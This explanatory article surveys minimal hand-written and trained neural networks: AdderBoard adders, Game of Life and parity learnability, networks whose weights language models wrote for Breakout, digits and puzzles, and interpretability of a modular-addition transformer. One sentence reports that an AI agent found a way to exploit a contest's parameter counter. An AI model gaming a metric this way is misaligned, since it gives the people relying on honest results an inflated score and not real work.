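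The running total needs at least 11 decimal digits of precision. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about 7, so the network uses 64-bit ones. In ks2048's forum thread *Smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers* (2026), a reader asked what such networks do with 11-digit numbers. This network would get them wrong because it relies on the 11-position spacing. Its designer says they can hand-code this network but not one that writes poetry. They also doubt that a transformer could learn these weights, partly because the huge logits would make training unstable.

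Other written adders do calculate the carry. Ganesan's 5-parameter network has a gate for the carry and computes it using the network's own earlier output. This can work because the carries can be worked out from the digits of the answer and the numbers being added. Suppose a network writes the units first, and a column with digits x and y has produced the digit z. Then x + y − z is 9 or 10 if the column carried, and −1 or 0 if it didn't.

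### Why the lowest counts are disputed

AdderBoard counts distinct parameters, so a value shared between several places counts once. Fixed formulas for positions don't count. These rules leave room for interpretation. The designer of the 36-parameter adder gets 95 by counting every non-zero entry, 36 by leaving out entries that only copy a value, and 28 by letting two parts share one set of digit values. *TinyAdder*, the code for this family of networks, also includes a 9-parameter version, with a comment that it pushes the rules. This version fills all its weight matrices from nine numbers and generates the digits 0 to 9 with a command that lists consecutive integers, so those ten values don't count.

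Designers can also move knowledge about the task into settings that the parameter count leaves out. One example is the rate at which ALiBi divides by ten, which alexlitz concedes in the write-up should arguably count. Several other entries with written weights use position formulas that repeat every 11 positions, the distance between matching digits of two ten-digit numbers with a plus sign between them.

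The investment firm Paradigm ran a separate contest with a stricter rule, under which frozen parameters and most stored constants count as well as trainable parameters (*About the Addition Competition*). Ganesan gives the previous AdderBoard record as 6 parameters on a disputed count and 10 on a strict one. In the session after the 5-parameter result, one of Ganesan's agents found a way to exploit the parameter counter. With so few parameters, a lower count may reflect a change in what someone stores as a weight more than a simpler method of adding.

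### Making small adders trainable

Random addition problems rarely contain long chains of carries. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add to exactly 9, which happens for one random pair in ten, so each further column makes a chain ten times rarer. A network can therefore get most of its training examples right without learning to handle long chains like the one in 9,999,999,999 + 1.

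Zarechnev first added extra examples with many carries and removed them once the network's accuracy was high. Accuracy then fell, the examples were added back, and the cycle repeated. Only about one random start in ten succeeded at 75 parameters. Zarechnev fixed this by making 80% of the early examples carry-heavy and then reducing that share to zero on a fixed schedule, regardless of accuracy. All three random starts then succeeded at 74 parameters. For the smaller models, the share falls between steps 15,000 and 45,000, according to the project's code page, which Zarechnev publishes under the name evindor. Three runs are a small sample, and the page lists only one successful start for the 57-parameter network. It also describes the write-up as a weekend project and "not a real scientific paper".

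The architecture also changed a lot. Zarechnev started from another entrant's 242-parameter design, looked for patterns in the trained weights, and built those patterns into the next version. In one model, the vectors for the ten digits lay on a nearly circular ellipse, so the next version generated all ten from a radius, a starting angle and a step. Zarechnev also saved parameters by deriving queries and keys from the same weights, an idea taken from an adder with written weights. By the end, training had to find only 57 numbers because the architecture already contained much of the solution.

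Zarechnev compares these 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 in written adders, and attributes the ratio of 1.43 (57 to 40) to gradient descent having to find the solution rather than being given it. The ratio would be 5.7 against the leaderboard's 10-parameter network, so it depends heavily on which written network we choose and how we count parameters. Training the written network's own architecture would give a fairer comparison.

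### The Game of Life

*It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (Springer and Kenyon, 2020) compares written weights with trained ones for Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. All other cells are dead at the next step.

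Their network is convolutional, which means that it applies the same small set of weights around every cell. Two ReLU neurons look at a 3 × 3 block of cells, a third combines their activations, and an output neuron converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Including biases, this takes 25 weights. Suitable values aren't hard to find. Let N be the number of live neighbours, and let C be 1 if the cell itself is alive and 0 if it is dead. The total s = 2N + C is 5, 6 or 7 in exactly the cases where the cell should be alive next. So the network only has to measure how far s is from 6:

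- h1 = ReLU(s − 6)
- h2 = ReLU(6 − s)
- h3 = ReLU(2 − h1 − h2)

The neuron h3 gives 1 or 2 for a cell that should be alive and 0 for one that should be dead, and the output neuron separates the two cases. Springer and Kenyon set weights for the same architecture by hand and got perfect accuracy.

They then trained 64 copies from random weights on a million random boards each. A run counted as a success only if the network learned the rule exactly. Three of the 64 (4.7%) succeeded. With three times as many hidden neurons (85 weights), more than half did. The minimal network for predicting two steps ahead has 48 weights and never succeeded in training. It took four times as many neurons for more than half of the runs to succeed. For three steps or more, even 24 times as many neurons wasn't enough.

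Small networks were also sensitive to their starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon took the starting weights of a successful run and flipped the sign of one, about 20% of the new runs failed. They connect this to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains many small subnetworks and that training succeeds because at least one of them starts with lucky weights. On this account, extra neurons help by providing more subnetworks that might start with lucky weights, and the finished solution doesn't need most of those neurons.

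Later researchers got minimal networks to learn the game without making them bigger. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024) concentrated on the choice of training data and reported that a single board could be enough to learn the rule. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, changed the function that the hidden neurons apply to their totals:

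| Function in the hidden neurons | Trainable weights | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 25 | 0 of 16 |
| Leaky ReLU (small fixed slope below zero) | 25 | 4 of 16 |
| SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Square | 25 | 15 of 16 |
| Parametric ReLU (learned slope below zero), other weights partly frozen | 23 | 128 of 128 |
| Quadratic with learned coefficients | 34 | 128 of 128 |

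Ahmed and Davis argue that ReLU suits the task badly because the rule depends on an interval, so too few neighbours and too many have the same effect. A quadratic function fits this well, since a cell should be alive exactly when (s − 6)² is at most 1. But the success of parametric ReLU suggests another cause. Ordinary ReLU is flat below zero, so a neuron that outputs 0 on every example gets no gradient and stops learning. A small fixed slope below zero removes that problem but raised the success rate only to a quarter, so the flat region can't be the full explanation either.

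Springer and Kenyon's 4.7% therefore applies to one combination of activation function, data and random starts. It is weak evidence about whether a 25-weight network can learn the Game of Life, which turned out to be easy with a different activation function. The training boards still mattered. Every activation function that Ahmed and Davis tested across different densities failed when 95% of the cells started alive, since such boards usually die out after one step.

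### Parity and sharp minima

Transformers have trouble learning parity for a reason that gets worse as the input gets longer. For strings of a fixed length n, we can write suitable weights as follows. An attention head gives every position an equal share, so its output m is the number of 1s divided by n. An MLP then turns m into the answer with a zigzag. For four bits, the formula is

output = 4·[ReLU(m) − 2·ReLU(m − ¼) + 2·ReLU(m − ½) − 2·ReLU(m − ¾)],

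which gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 as the number of 1s goes from zero to four. David Chiang and Peter Cholak published an explicit transformer for parity in 2022, so the task is certainly expressible.

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin explain why parity is hard to learn. A function is sensitive if changing one bit of the input often changes the answer. Parity is as sensitive as possible, because changing any bit changes the answer. Majority, which asks whether more than half of the bits are 1, is much less sensitive, because changing one bit changes the answer only when the count is close. They show that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum of the loss.

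A minimum is a setting of the weights where the loss is lower than at all nearby settings. If the minimum is flat, slightly different weights work almost as well, but if it is steep, or sharp, a small change ruins the network. The zigzag shows how this happens. With 100 bits, each extra 1 raises m by only 0.01, so if a slightly wrong bias also raises m by 0.01, the network gets every string wrong. If the bias raises m by 0.02, nearly every answer is right again. The loss therefore goes up and down over tiny distances, and its slope at one point gives gradient descent little information about where the solution lies. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) likewise attributes the difficulty to a loss that oscillates strongly close to some of the key weights.

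Hahn and Rofin also measured the effect in trained transformers. As the strings got longer, the loss around solutions became steeper for parity, but its steepness hardly changed for majority. This is better evidence about learnability than earlier proofs gave. Those proofs showed that a simplified transformer, in which each head attends to exactly one position, can't express parity. Transformers with ordinary softmax attention can express it, so the proofs don't explain why they fail to learn it.

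The result concerns training on inputs and final answers, and intermediate results can make a task much easier. If a network has to report the parity of the string so far after every bit, each report is just the exclusive-or of the previous report and the new bit. Researchers at the University of Chicago used a similar idea for multiplication. A two-layer transformer that had failed completely under standard training reached 99% accuracy when they added a second loss for predicting the running sums. But to add such a loss, someone has to know which intermediate results are useful. The carry-heavy examples and the circular digit vectors in the small adders required similar knowledge, though none of these methods requires anyone to choose the final weights.

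### Written and trained solutions can differ

Even when training succeeds, the network may not use the method a person would have written. *67 Parameters. Perfect Addition* shows how an earlier version of Zarechnev's adder works. The ten digits lie along an arc, with larger digits higher up. The attention head averages the two digits in a column, so the height of the average indicates their sum. Two hidden neurons then detect whether the sum is at least 10. The network adds column by column and never computes the running total that alexlitz's design depends on, and it has no attention score that encodes powers of ten.

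Closely related networks can also handle carries differently. Zarechnev reports that the 67-parameter adder anticipates carries from the input digits, while the 57-parameter one passes them along through the digits it has already written. The main change between the two was the use of one matrix for three jobs. The write-up offers less evidence for the difference in carrying than for the accuracy scores.

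Training sometimes finds the designer's solution. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* (Liu, February 2026) presents a design for an adder that uses a convolution instead of attention and so wouldn't qualify for AdderBoard. Liu calculated that about ten parameters would be enough for 99.5% accuracy if the convolution weighted three neighbouring columns by 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The network would fail only on the rare sums where a carry runs through several consecutive columns. Liu expected weights of such different sizes to be hard to learn, and the smallest network reported to have learned the task had 181 parameters. But the weights in its first convolution were roughly in the ratio 1:10:100, as in the design. Training may have arrived at the same solution because a convolution that covers only three columns leaves few other ways to estimate a carry.

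## Networks whose weights were written by language models

The written networks for addition and the Game of Life have few enough weights for a person to choose them one by one. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT reported in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, that a language model could write networks with tens of thousands of weights. The post gave the practice its name, and follow-up studies began to appear the next day. These studies are mostly unreviewed preprints, and many of their results rest on only a few runs.

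Slightly earlier, *NeuroGen* (2025) proposed generating weights with a language model that is first trained on saved copies of existing networks. The November experiments used general-purpose models without this training.

### A Breakout network in one reply

Breakout is an arcade game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The MIT researchers used a miniature version with a 10 × 10 board. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a description of the game, its source code and the architecture of an empty network. Astra wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply, without tools for running code or testing the network. The network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons each, so the total implies 600 inputs and six outputs.

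The network scored 517. The researchers also trained a network of the same architecture for 500 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and it scored 25.

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the writing experiment three times and got scores of 514, 550 and 307. To check whether Astra was reproducing a Breakout network from its training data, they made two altered games, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. The networks Astra wrote for the altered games averaged 515 on both, while its network for the standard game scored 0.5 and 0.0 on them. Astra was therefore almost certainly working from the rules in the prompt.

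Results were more mixed on other games and with other models. Astra averaged 66 on Asterix, compared with 53 in the MIT post, but reached only 26 on Seaquest, about half the post's figure. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote two networks that scored about 450 on the left-right-swapped version of Breakout, but in 5 of 9 runs it used up its output limit before writing any weights.

The comparison with training is much weaker than the writing result. The score of 25 comes from the MIT researchers' own training runs, which Goworek and colleagues did not repeat. They cite a 2024 paper by Kong, Wu and Zhang, in which a tuned version of PPO averaged 679.3 on the same miniature Breakout. The two set-ups may count scores differently, but the MIT baseline was probably badly tuned, so we can't conclude from it that writing weights beats training at Breakout.

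### How the Breakout network works

Only 815 of the network's weights are non-zero, and only six of the 32 neurons in its first layer do anything. Two of the six track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will come down, including bounces off the side walls. The second layer then moves the paddle towards that column. The network ignores the bricks and just keeps returning the ball.

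One layer can predict the landing column because the board is small. The ball occupies a single cell, and the inputs also mark its trail, the cell it has just left. The ball's column minus the trail's column is a weighted sum of the inputs, and its sign gives the direction. The weights can also serve as a lookup table for the landing column. If a ball moving right from a cell will come down in column 6, the weight from that cell can be 6, and the designer can work out any bounces in advance.

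The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, so its neurons act as on/off switches. The PPO-trained network uses nearly all of its weights, and their median size is 0.08, compared with 10 for the non-zero weights in Astra's network.

Goworek and colleagues asked two AI agents, one running Astra and the other Opus 5.5, to translate the network into Python. The agents had the weights and the game's source code. They could do calculations on the weights but were told not to run the network or simulate the game. Both finished in about six minutes or less. Their programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 test states and had the same average score over 1,000 games, 502.9. The agents also succeeded when they knew nothing about the game, and worked out that the inputs formed a 10 × 10 grid.

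Few networks of this size have been explained so completely, but this one was unusually easy to explain because Astra planned what each neuron would do before setting the weights. The agents also translated networks written by three other models into programs, which reproduced the networks' mistakes. One of those networks scored only 1. Because language models wrote all of these networks, the experiment doesn't show that the agents could do the same for a network trained with PPO.

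Language models could write good programs for these games before they could write good networks. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra, from September, writes networks that score between half and two-thirds as much as its own programs. Earlier models could already work out the strategy, so the new skill is turning it into weights.

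### Handwritten digits

Breakout suits this approach because a few exact rules are enough to play it well. Nobody has such rules for recognising a handwritten 9, which people write in many ways. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, again in one reply and without tools. Astra saw none of the 60,000 training images.

| Method | What it takes from the training images | Accuracy |
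|---|---|---|
| Astra's written networks (three runs) | Nothing | 46.0% to 55.7%, average 49.6% |
| Comparing each image with the average image of each digit | Ten average images | 82.0% |
| Training the same architecture | Everything gradient descent can use | 96.7% |

Astra designed all three networks the same way. The first layer detects patches of ink, strokes and the insides of loops, and the second matches these against several imagined versions of each digit. The networks recognised 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17% to 23% of the 9s, where guessing would score about 10%. Astra did equally well when asked for a network for digits turned on their side, so it wasn't recalling stored weights here either.

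The template method in the middle row could itself be a written network. Let *x* be the new image and *μ* the average image of one digit. The squared distance between them is

|x|² − 2μ·x + |μ|².

The first term is the same for all ten digits, so the closest average is the one with the highest μ·x − ½|μ|². One neuron per digit can calculate this, with that digit's average image as its weights and −½|μ|² as its bias. The network has 7,850 weights and biases in total. Anyone with the ten average images could write it in a few minutes, and it would score 82%.

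Astra didn't have those images, and its general knowledge of how digits look was a poor substitute. Unlike in Breakout, it had neither exact rules nor the information needed to do without them. Goworek and colleagues tried no other task of this kind.

### Games the models had never seen

A language model's training data may include good strategies for a famous game like Breakout, even if it includes no network that plays it. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) instead used 20 families of unpublished puzzle games. Each family has 6 to 12 levels, and Lehmann withheld about half of them. A language model received the game's source code, without the withheld levels or any solver, and had to write a network that could play those levels. It could revise the network up to three times after receiving the network's results on the other levels.

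All the networks had the same architecture, with 57,289 weights. One layer ran 128 times for each move, which suited step-by-step methods such as searching outwards from a position to find a path through a maze. In other versions of the test, the language models designed their own architecture or wrote a Python program instead. The table gives the percentage of attempts at withheld levels that succeeded.

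| Model | Weights in the fixed architecture | Weights in its own architecture | Python program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56% | 90% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 43% | 84% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 68% | 97% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 33% | 74% | 98% |

The gap between networks and programs grew as the games got harder. In the fixed architecture, the networks written by these four models succeeded in 89% of attempts on easy games, 40% on medium games, 27% on hard games and 0% on the one very hard game. The programs written by the same models succeeded in at least 96% of attempts at every difficulty level.

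Lehmann also trained the fixed architecture on the levels that the language models had seen. The best of these trained networks succeeded in 95% of attempts from the starting positions used in training, but in 11% of attempts at withheld levels. Redrawing familiar levels in a new style cut its success rate from 92% to 13%. The same change lowered the success rate of Astra's written networks by one percentage point.

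The two methods had very different information, so this result isn't clear evidence that writing weights works better than learning them. The source code contains the rules and shows that the colours have no fixed meaning, while the trained networks had to infer all this from 15 to 30 starting positions per family. When Lehmann included the withheld levels in training, the same architecture succeeded in 90% of attempts at them, compared with Astra's 56%. Gradient descent can therefore find weights that play these levels when given the right examples. Lehmann accordingly presents the result as a comparison of information, not as a test of learning.

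Weaker models had more trouble with networks than with programs. In Lehmann's study, the five weaker models succeeded on 45% to 86% of their first attempts at programs, but on 6% to 25% of their first attempts at networks of their own design. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) found a similarly wide spread on six tasks that start from a network of zeros. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.863, Opus 5.5 scored 0.829, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 0.369 and DeepSeek v4-flash scored 0. These figures come from one or two runs per task, and they are lower bounds because any run that the automatic checks flagged counts as zero until a person reviews it.

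### Training a written network further

One reason to put a strategy into weights rather than only into a program is that gradient descent might then improve it. Towell and Shavlik built their 1994 rule compiler for this purpose. Lehmann tried it on game-playing networks with written weights, but training with PPO reduced their success rate from 50% to 1%.

The written weights were extremely fragile. When Lehmann added random noise one ten-millionth the size of a typical weight, success fell from 51% to 31%. Most of the damage came from noise in weights that should have been exactly zero. By the first checkpoint Lehmann saved during PPO, training had changed the weights about a thousand times as much as this noise had. A random change of that size did equal damage, so the networks would have failed whichever direction PPO had moved the weights.

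Lehmann then asked for weights that could withstand noise. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote some that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but their success rates fell by three and eight percentage points, respectively. PPO's first update to these networks was 10 to 100 times larger than before, and it still destroyed most of their ability. The architectures that Astra had designed for itself also trained poorly. They succeeded in 89% of attempts with Astra's weights, but in 1% after training from random weights. Many of them had no gradient at the start of training.

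These games reward a player only for finishing a level, and the fine-tuning result depends mainly on three or four of the families. Results were better on a task with smoother feedback. In *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, Timo Oksanen had Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable write steering networks for a tractor. Each model started with all 253 weights set to zero and had 25 simulated drives for feedback. Both produced a working controller, while an evolutionary search with the same number of drives found none. Gradient descent reached higher accuracy but used far more simulation, and Oksanen reports that the written controllers were a good starting point for it.

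The written controllers also steered a real tractor without anyone taking over. Their errors were of the same order as those of pure pursuit, a classic method that steers towards a point ahead on the path. Each model had only one session, so we don't know how reliably it could repeat this. Still, the result suggests that Lehmann's networks failed because of their task and switch-like design, and that written networks in general may not be so fragile.

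### Known algorithms and rough rules for language

Mehta and colleagues gave their agents more chances to revise. An agent writes a small transformer's weights in code, sees the transformer's score on 200 examples, and tries again 30 to 50 times. The agent may not use training, and a second language model checks its work for violations. On 13 tasks with known algorithms, such as multiplication, sorting and normalising dates, all 26 runs with Opus 5.5 ended with 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples.

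The agents mostly translated textbook methods into weights. To find the greatest common divisor of A and B, the network repeatedly replaces the pair with (|A − B|, min(A, B)). This never changes the greatest common divisor, because any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference. Starting from 12 and 18, the pairs are (6, 12), (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), so the answer is 6. Three ReLU neurons are enough for each step, for example

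- h1 = ReLU(A − B)
- h2 = ReLU(B − A)
- h3 = ReLU(B)

since |A − B| = h1 + h2 and min(A, B) = h3 − h2. The network repeats its block of three neurons 1,000 times. Among numbers up to 999, the slowest pair is 999 and 1, which takes exactly 1,000 steps. The pair 5,000 and 1 would take 5,001, so perfect accuracy on the test says nothing about larger numbers.

Most runs reached near-perfect accuracy early and used the remaining attempts to make the network smaller. The smallest perfect networks had a median of 166 weights for Opus 5.5, 41,600 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 100,000 for Haiku 5.5.

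Language tasks have no textbook method, and the agents did worse on them. On three of four tasks, their networks clearly beat always giving the most common answer. On the fourth, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, they did worse than that. The best network for judging whether a text is positive or negative has a neuron for each of 1,515 word patterns that the agent wrote down. A second attention layer looks back for a word such as "not" and reverses any positive evidence that follows it, and a last layer adds up the evidence. These rules are easy to read, and they clearly leave out much of how language works.

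### Rebuilding a network from 200 words

Someone who understands a network should be able to describe it well enough for another person to rebuild it. Mehta and colleagues used this as a test of understanding. Opus 5.5 described the best network for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session of the same model then wrote a new network from only the description and the task.

All the rebuilt networks for algorithmic tasks were 100% accurate, and those for language tasks lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on average. The perfect scores aren't very informative, because Opus 5.5 can solve the algorithmic tasks without any description. Mehta and colleagues therefore also had the model rebuild each network without a description, as a control. Networks rebuilt from a description had on average 1.74 times as many weights as the original, while those in the control had 2,043 times as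 many. On the language tasks, the correlation between the rebuilt network's answers and the original's was 0.74 with a description and 0.51 without.

So the descriptions conveyed the particular design as well as the task. They could be so short partly because the reader already knew the standard methods. "Use Euclid's algorithm by subtraction" is enough only for a model that already knows the algorithm. The agents were also told to make networks that people could understand, so the test is weak evidence of how many words it would take to describe a trained network.

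### Models of brain activity

Mehta and colleagues used the same approach to predict brain activity, where scientists want an explanation as well as a prediction. The part of the network written by the language model turns an image, word or sound into features. Ordinary regression then fits a last layer from the features to the brain recordings, so some of the weights are learned from data.

To predict brain responses in people looking at photographs, the agents wrote a program that combines 14 kinds of calculation, such as detecting edges at different angles and measuring how contours curve. On a second dataset that the agents had not used, the program's predictions for the early visual areas had a correlation of 0.443 with the measured responses, compared with 0.400 for the best of seven older readable models. The program did about as well in these areas as AlexNet, a trained image-recognition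 network, but in higher visual areas it scored 0.317 to AlexNet's 0.391. Fresh sessions given a 185-word summary rebuilt most of the program, reaching a correlation of 0.451 on the original dataset, compared with 0.488 for the original program.

The most useful result came from a flaw in the data. For people listening to stories, a single revision raised the correlation from 0.067 to 0.104, above the 0.079 reached with features from the language model GPT-2 XL. When the researchers read the new features, they found that they encoded only how far into the story each word came. This raised the correlation because the recordings start unusually high and end unusually low whatever the story is about. With an opaque model, people might easily have mistaken the increase for better modelling of language.

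Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the agents combined known ideas rather than inventing new ones. The agents also never built deep hierarchies, in which each layer builds on the features of the previous one. This may explain why the written models did about as well as trained networks in early visual areas but not in higher ones.

### Science questions and stored facts

In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Hyunjong Ok and Jaeho Lee asked three language models to write networks that answer multiple-choice science questions, and gave each model only ten examples. When the models could choose the architecture, all three built a table of facts with a fixed way of looking them up.

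Opus 5.5's first table has 4,288 rows, each holding a fact from one plain sentence. The network scores an option by multiplying how well a fact matches the question by how well the same fact matches the option, so a useful fact has to match both. In a test question about which adaptation helps a bird fly, the fact that hollow bones make birds light enough to fly gives the option "hollow bones" a score of 70. The best facts for the other three options give them scores between 13 and 22.

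The full network answers 50.8% of the 3,530 test questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. Using only the best fact for each option still gives 49.1%. Deleting one fact changes about one answer on the test. After several rounds of revision, the best of the written networks reached 54.4%, but only 37.8% on the harder questions. Small networks that Ok and Lee trained from scratch on 3,358 labelled questions reached 32.7% at best. A pretrained language model with 752 million weights reached 82.1% after fine-tuning on the same questions.

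The network's ability therefore comes mostly from associations that the language model recalled and wrote down. The table stores each fact separately, as Lillicrap and Kording thought a network would have to. A language model can easily write thousands of such facts, but a few thousand are far from enough. Putting the facts into an ordinary transformer gave worse results. Opus 5.5's transformer did less well than a plain keyword search through the sentences, probably because the stored facts overlapped and interfered with one another.

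### Are these programs in network form?

Lehmann hypothesizes that a language model first works out a solution in symbols and then expresses it in weights, so the result is a program in the form of a network. In the networks that the four strongest models designed for themselves, 93% of the weights are exactly zero, and 90% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two. "A and B" becomes a multiplication, and "not x" becomes 1 − min(ReLU(x), 1). Lehmann found the same pattern in 21 networks for language tasks from Mehta and colleagues' project, where 99% of the weights are zero.

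The ability to write the program also seems to be necessary for writing the network. In the fixed architecture, a model's first attempt at a network succeeded at least half the time in 19 combinations of model and game, and in all 19 the same model's first attempt at a program also succeeded at least half the time. Oksanen describes a similar result by Sato and colleagues, whose written networks gave exact solutions to differential equations only where the language model had built in a known solution.

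This evidence has limits. Lehmann points out that any output format harder than Python would probably produce the same pattern. The experiments also banned fitting and searching, which pushes a model towards weights it can justify one at a time. "Program" is also a loose description of some of these networks. Astra's digit network doesn't carry out a correct rule but is still right half the time, and the science tables consist mainly of facts. But for all of these networks, a language model could state the contents in words or code before writing any weights.

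The MIT researchers also hope for cheaper optimisation and AI systems that improve themselves by changing their weights. According to Goworek and colleagues, the post doesn't test self-improvement, and having a frontier model write a small network may well cost more than training one. The written game networks are also slow to run. Lehmann measured a median of 36 milliseconds per move on one processor thread for networks that the models had designed themselves, compared with 0.8 milliseconds for a Python program.

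Writing weights this way also depends on training, because the writer is itself a trained network. Astra and Opus 5.5 learned about ball games, Euclid's algorithm and the bones of birds by gradient descent, and nobody can read that knowledge directly from their weights. A model can pass on the knowledge it can put into words or code. That was enough to produce a strong network for Breakout, but the network for handwritten digits was only about 50% accurate.

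## Small trained networks that have been taken apart

The language models that wrote networks for Breakout and science questions started with a method or a list of facts. Reverse-engineering starts with trained weights and works back to the method. Researchers have got furthest with small networks that do arithmetic. The best-known case is a transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that on a 12-hour clock 10 + 5 is 3.

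### A transformer that adds angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network has four attention heads and an MLP of 512 ReLU neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorised the answers for those pairs but didn't get the others right. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

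A network that gives the right answer for thousands of pairs it never saw must have a general method. Nanda and colleagues found one with four steps:

1. The embedding places each number on a circle. The number *a* goes to the angle *wa*, where w = 2πk/113 and the frequency *k* is a whole number. The network stores the angle as two activations, cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the angles of *a* and *b*, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
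3. The output weights for each possible answer *c* are cos(wc) and sin(wc). Multiplying these by the results of step 2 and adding gives cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.
4. The network does this at several frequencies at once and adds up the scores. The logit for *c* is therefore a weighted sum of terms cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

A smaller case shows how this works. Let the modulus be 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so the right answer is 1. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The 3 is at 154.3° and the 5 at 257.1°, which add up to 411.4°. This is a full turn plus 51.4°, and 51.4° is the angle of 1. Since full turns don't affect sines and cosines, the network never has to subtract the 7. The scores for each possible answer are:

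| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the right answer the highest score, but the wrong answers 0 and 2 score almost as high. Adding the other frequencies makes the gap much larger.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency barely separates the right answer, which scores 1, from the highest-scoring wrong answers. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 and a full turn is 113. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. The trained network uses five of the 56 distinct frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer off by 8 would score about 1.4.

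Step 2 is the difficult one because it needs products of activations, but an ordinary layer of weights only computes weighted sums. An attention head can compute products because it multiplies a value by a share of attention, and both can depend on the input. In two of the four heads, which work at frequencies 35 and 52, the share given to *a* rises and falls as a wave in *a* and *b*, and the head multiplies this wave by values of the same frequency. The other two heads mostly make the original sines and cosines larger, so the MLP has to produce most of the products at the remaining frequencies.

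### The evidence for the angle method

The pattern is visible in the weights without running the network. Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of waves, and random weights would contain all frequencies about equally. The trained embedding contains only six to any noticeable extent, and later parts of the network use five of those. The weights from the 512 neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder has a norm less than 0.55% of the full matrix's.

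The activations fit the method too. When Nanda and colleagues combined the neurons' activations using the output weights for one wave, the result was close to a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). This formula explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the results across all inputs. Individual neurons were also fairly simple. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and their products, explained more than 85% of the variance.

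A close fit doesn't prove that the network relies on the part that fits. Nanda and colleagues therefore also used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten waves in the neurons' output | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
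| Remove the ten waves from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Guessing evenly among the 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so removing the ten waves makes the network worse than guessing, while removing everything else slightly improves it. This is strong evidence that the network relies on these five frequencies, but weaker evidence about how the MLP produces the products, because the neuron formulas describe the activations but were not derived from the weights.

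Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method, but each had only three or four frequencies, and these were mostly different. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains this for a simpler two-layer network, in which each neuron's random starting weights determine its final frequency. The particular numbers 14 or 35 therefore have no deeper explanation, and a designer could choose the frequencies fairly freely.

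Knowing the method also let Nanda and colleagues look for it earlier in training. They removed the five frequencies from saved copies of the network and measured how much worse it did on the training pairs. Removing them began to hurt performance more after about 1,400 passes, although accuracy on new pairs stayed low until after about 9,400. The general method was therefore forming gradually before the apparently sudden jump in accuracy. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, then removed the memorised answers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, later researchers described grokking as a competition between the memorised and general solutions, and correctly predicted that a network could lose the general one after learning it.

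### The clock and the pizza

Training can also produce methods other than the angle method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59 and fixed the attention in some of them, so that every position always received the same weight. Such a network can't multiply in its attention heads, but it still reached 100% accuracy.

These networks also place numbers on circles. They then take the average of the two points, which only requires addition. The average is

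½(cos wa + cos wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2),

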